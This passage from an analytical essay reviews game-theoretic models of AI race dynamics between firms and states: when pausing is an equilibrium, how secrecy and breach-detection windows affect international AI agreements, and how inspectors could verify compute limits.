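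In the example, slowing to half speed costs a firm 25 percentage points of growth a year. If its rival slows down too, the firm recovers 15 of them, because the rival's progress then does it less harm. Slowing down together therefore costs 10 points and slowing down alone costs 25. These two costs separate three ranges of risk:

- If λ is below 0.1, the firms race. Either could do better than pacing by racing, whatever the other did.
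- If λ is between 0.1 and 0.25, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- If λ is above 0.25, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. A firm with a small lead would slow down even if its rival never did, because while it leads, its own speed determines the risk.

In general, the limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Faster safety research lowers both, because the firms then give up less growth by keeping to the threshold.

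An agreement could also come too late to be worth keeping, even if the firms could all observe each other. If they are already above the threshold at the start, they have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, and the danger continues while they wait. With λ at 0.2, two level firms would do better to race on if the wait were longer than about two years.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. A firm can then build a lead by racing in secret for the whole lag, and keep it when the rival finds out and starts racing too.

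The table applies their formulas to the same example.

| Disaster risk λ (per year) | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What can last if progress is visible | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing | None |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | 6.7 | Either | 11 months |
| 0.20 | 4 | 6.7 | Either | 5.9 years |
| 0.30 | 2.9 | 6.7 | Pacing | Any |

Secrecy does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing. With any lag, racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk, so firms may race even when the technology is very dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work.

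### Renewed racing and the gamma assumption

In this model, the firms can sustain pacing by agreeing that both will pace until one breaks the agreement, and that both will race permanently after that. This resembles the gamma assumption, because the firm left behind acts in its own interest rather than to do harm. The threat to race is credible in the middle range of risk, where racing is the best reply to a racing rival.

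Barrett's objection to permanent punishments also applies here, because once both firms were racing, both would gain by agreeing to pace again. Fudenberg and Koh describe another equilibrium that avoids this problem, where the firm that is behind races only until it has caught up. This equilibrium requires each firm to see how far the other has got.

Neither equilibrium can show whether a coalition would break up after an exit, because when one of two parties leaves, the other is a singleton under both the gamma and the delta assumption. But if the United States, China and a third country had all paused and the third broke the agreement, the other two could keep pausing, restart as a team or race each other. Under MIRI's draft treaty, they would stay together and disable the third country's hardware if necessary, a harsher response than either assumption describes.

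### How bad losing control would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would want a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of getting superintelligence first, but a state that races and wins has an assumed 15% chance of losing control of the system. A safe win is worth 1. The value of a safe loss depends on the size of the winner's advantage, and is 0 if the winner takes everything.

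The result depends on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues distinguish four outcomes, called worlds. The ranges below follow from their formulas if the winner takes everything and the better-placed state is fairly likely, but not certain, to win.

| World | What the states do | Cost of losing control, evenly matched states | Cost of losing control, leader with a 73% chance of winning |
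|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 0.76 | Below 0.70 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what they expect | 0.76 to 2.16 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 0.70 to 1.57 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 2.16 | Above 1.57 |

Subversion is the awkward case for an agreement because the leader is so worried about losing control that it would pause even while the laggard raced. The laggard can take advantage of that.

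A government that thought superintelligence might kill everyone would surely put the cost well above 2.16, which is encouraging, but the table's ranges depend heavily on the assumptions. If racing gave the same advantage in speed with only a 5% risk, evenly matched states would race at any cost below 4.3, and would be sure to pause only above 9.6. Roussel and colleagues cite polls, open letters and new government safety institutes as evidence that governments' estimates of the cost are rising. These show growing concern, but not how a government would weigh a loss of control against defeat by a rival. The model also has each state choose only once, so it doesn't cover a state breaking an agreement and being found out.

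### How long the others have

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time the other parties would have to respond to a breach. In its scenario, two countries pause AI development, then the one that is six months behind secretly resumes. It needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because 81% of its initial progress comes from picking up the leader's advances, and this contribution disappears as the gap closes. The leader therefore has 12 months to detect the breach and restart.

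The window shrinks as the pause goes on because the countries keep adding computing power. If computing power doubles every six months, the follower needs 8.6 months to catch up after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months at the start of the pause. These figures use illustrative inputs, but any growth in computing power during a pause shrinks the window.

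The leader must be willing to respond as well as able to do so in time. In Gan's main example, the leader prefers restarting to watching its rival advance. Gan also tries a more dangerous scenario, in which a race begun at the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. It becomes credible only after six months of safety research. The danger of a race should discourage a country from breaking the agreement, but it can also discourage the other country from responding.

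Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the paused frontier, which may overstate how much being overtaken matters. In the same scenario, a leader that waited out a full three-year pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts. A follower's secret advance is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead before the leader builds that AI.

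Actual lags may be shorter than six months. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap to the best existing models is wider.

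If only the closed developers stopped, open-weight developers that had relied entirely on their own research would close a three-month lag in about three months. Those that had depended on the leaders as much as Gan's follower does would take about six. Countries that could never have trained a model at the leaders' level could then download one, so an agreement that leaves out the main open-weight developers would not keep outsiders behind for long.

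### Proposals and talks in late 2026

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed a July 2026 letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The inside evaluators would reduce the secrecy that makes pacing hard to sustain. But each wait would use up most of a three-month lead if foreign developers did not wait too.

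Gan finds that rules for only one country can backfire. A monthly limit on risk that only the leader obeys lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the overall chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage.

The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but the measures they are discussing fall far short of a pause. They held their first AI dialogue of the year in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Days later, both governments announced regular exchanges on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen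 to establish "minimum guardrails". The United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

An incident channel could keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for a breach, but it would not expose a secret project. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own sake and shares what it learns. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, likewise want the two countries to exchange technical practices without bargaining.

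This kind of cooperation can be sustained without threats because neither side's actions depend on the other's. Under pacing they do, so it needs verification.

### What inspectors would have to find, and how fast

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into three parts. Inspectors have to make sure that monitored data centres do nothing forbidden, that every new AI chip goes to a monitored site, and that nobody has kept a hidden stock of older chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first part feasible because inspectors can cut a site's power if necessary, and the second because only a handful of companies can make advanced chips.

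Hidden stocks of chips are harder to find. Epoch AI has located facilities that hold only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it looked only for large facilities. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million untraced. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

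The limit in the agreement determines how much a small site matters. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100 in training. It would exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty in about three days, but would take about eight years to reach the limit of 10²⁷ in MacAskill's plan. Under MIRI's limit, inspectors would have to find the site before the training began.

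Gan cites an American assessment of START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty. The assessment distinguished collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready. To answer a violation in time, countries must do all three before the violator catches up. In Gan's main example, the countries can sustain an agreement for almost 19 months if the leader can restart at once, but for only 11 if restarting takes two months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months.

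Monitoring good enough to deter a breach may still miss most breaches. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a renewed race is worth 1, and an undetected breach is worth 3.2 to the country that commits it. A 32% chance of detecting a breach in time therefore makes it unprofitable, but a country that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, at more than three times the cost that either country would accept.

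The parties also need evidence that the others have stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, faster news can lead each to wait for proof that the other has stopped, even though both would have stopped immediately if the news had been slower.

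Special chips could speed up detection or prevent some violations outright. Aarne and Petrie compare chips that only report how they are being used with chips that block forbidden work. If reporting chips reveal a breach, everyone can respond immediately, but all the computing power covered by the agreement could then be used in a race. Chips that block forbidden work prevent this as long as the restrictions work. But if one country gets around them, its rivals' chips remain restricted, so its head start is larger than it would be with reporting chips.

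An open withdrawal is easier to answer than a secret breach. START allowed a country to withdraw with six months' notice, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's example, after two years of the pause, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. Six months' notice would therefore protect the leader only if the follower kept to the limits, under inspection, until the notice ran out.
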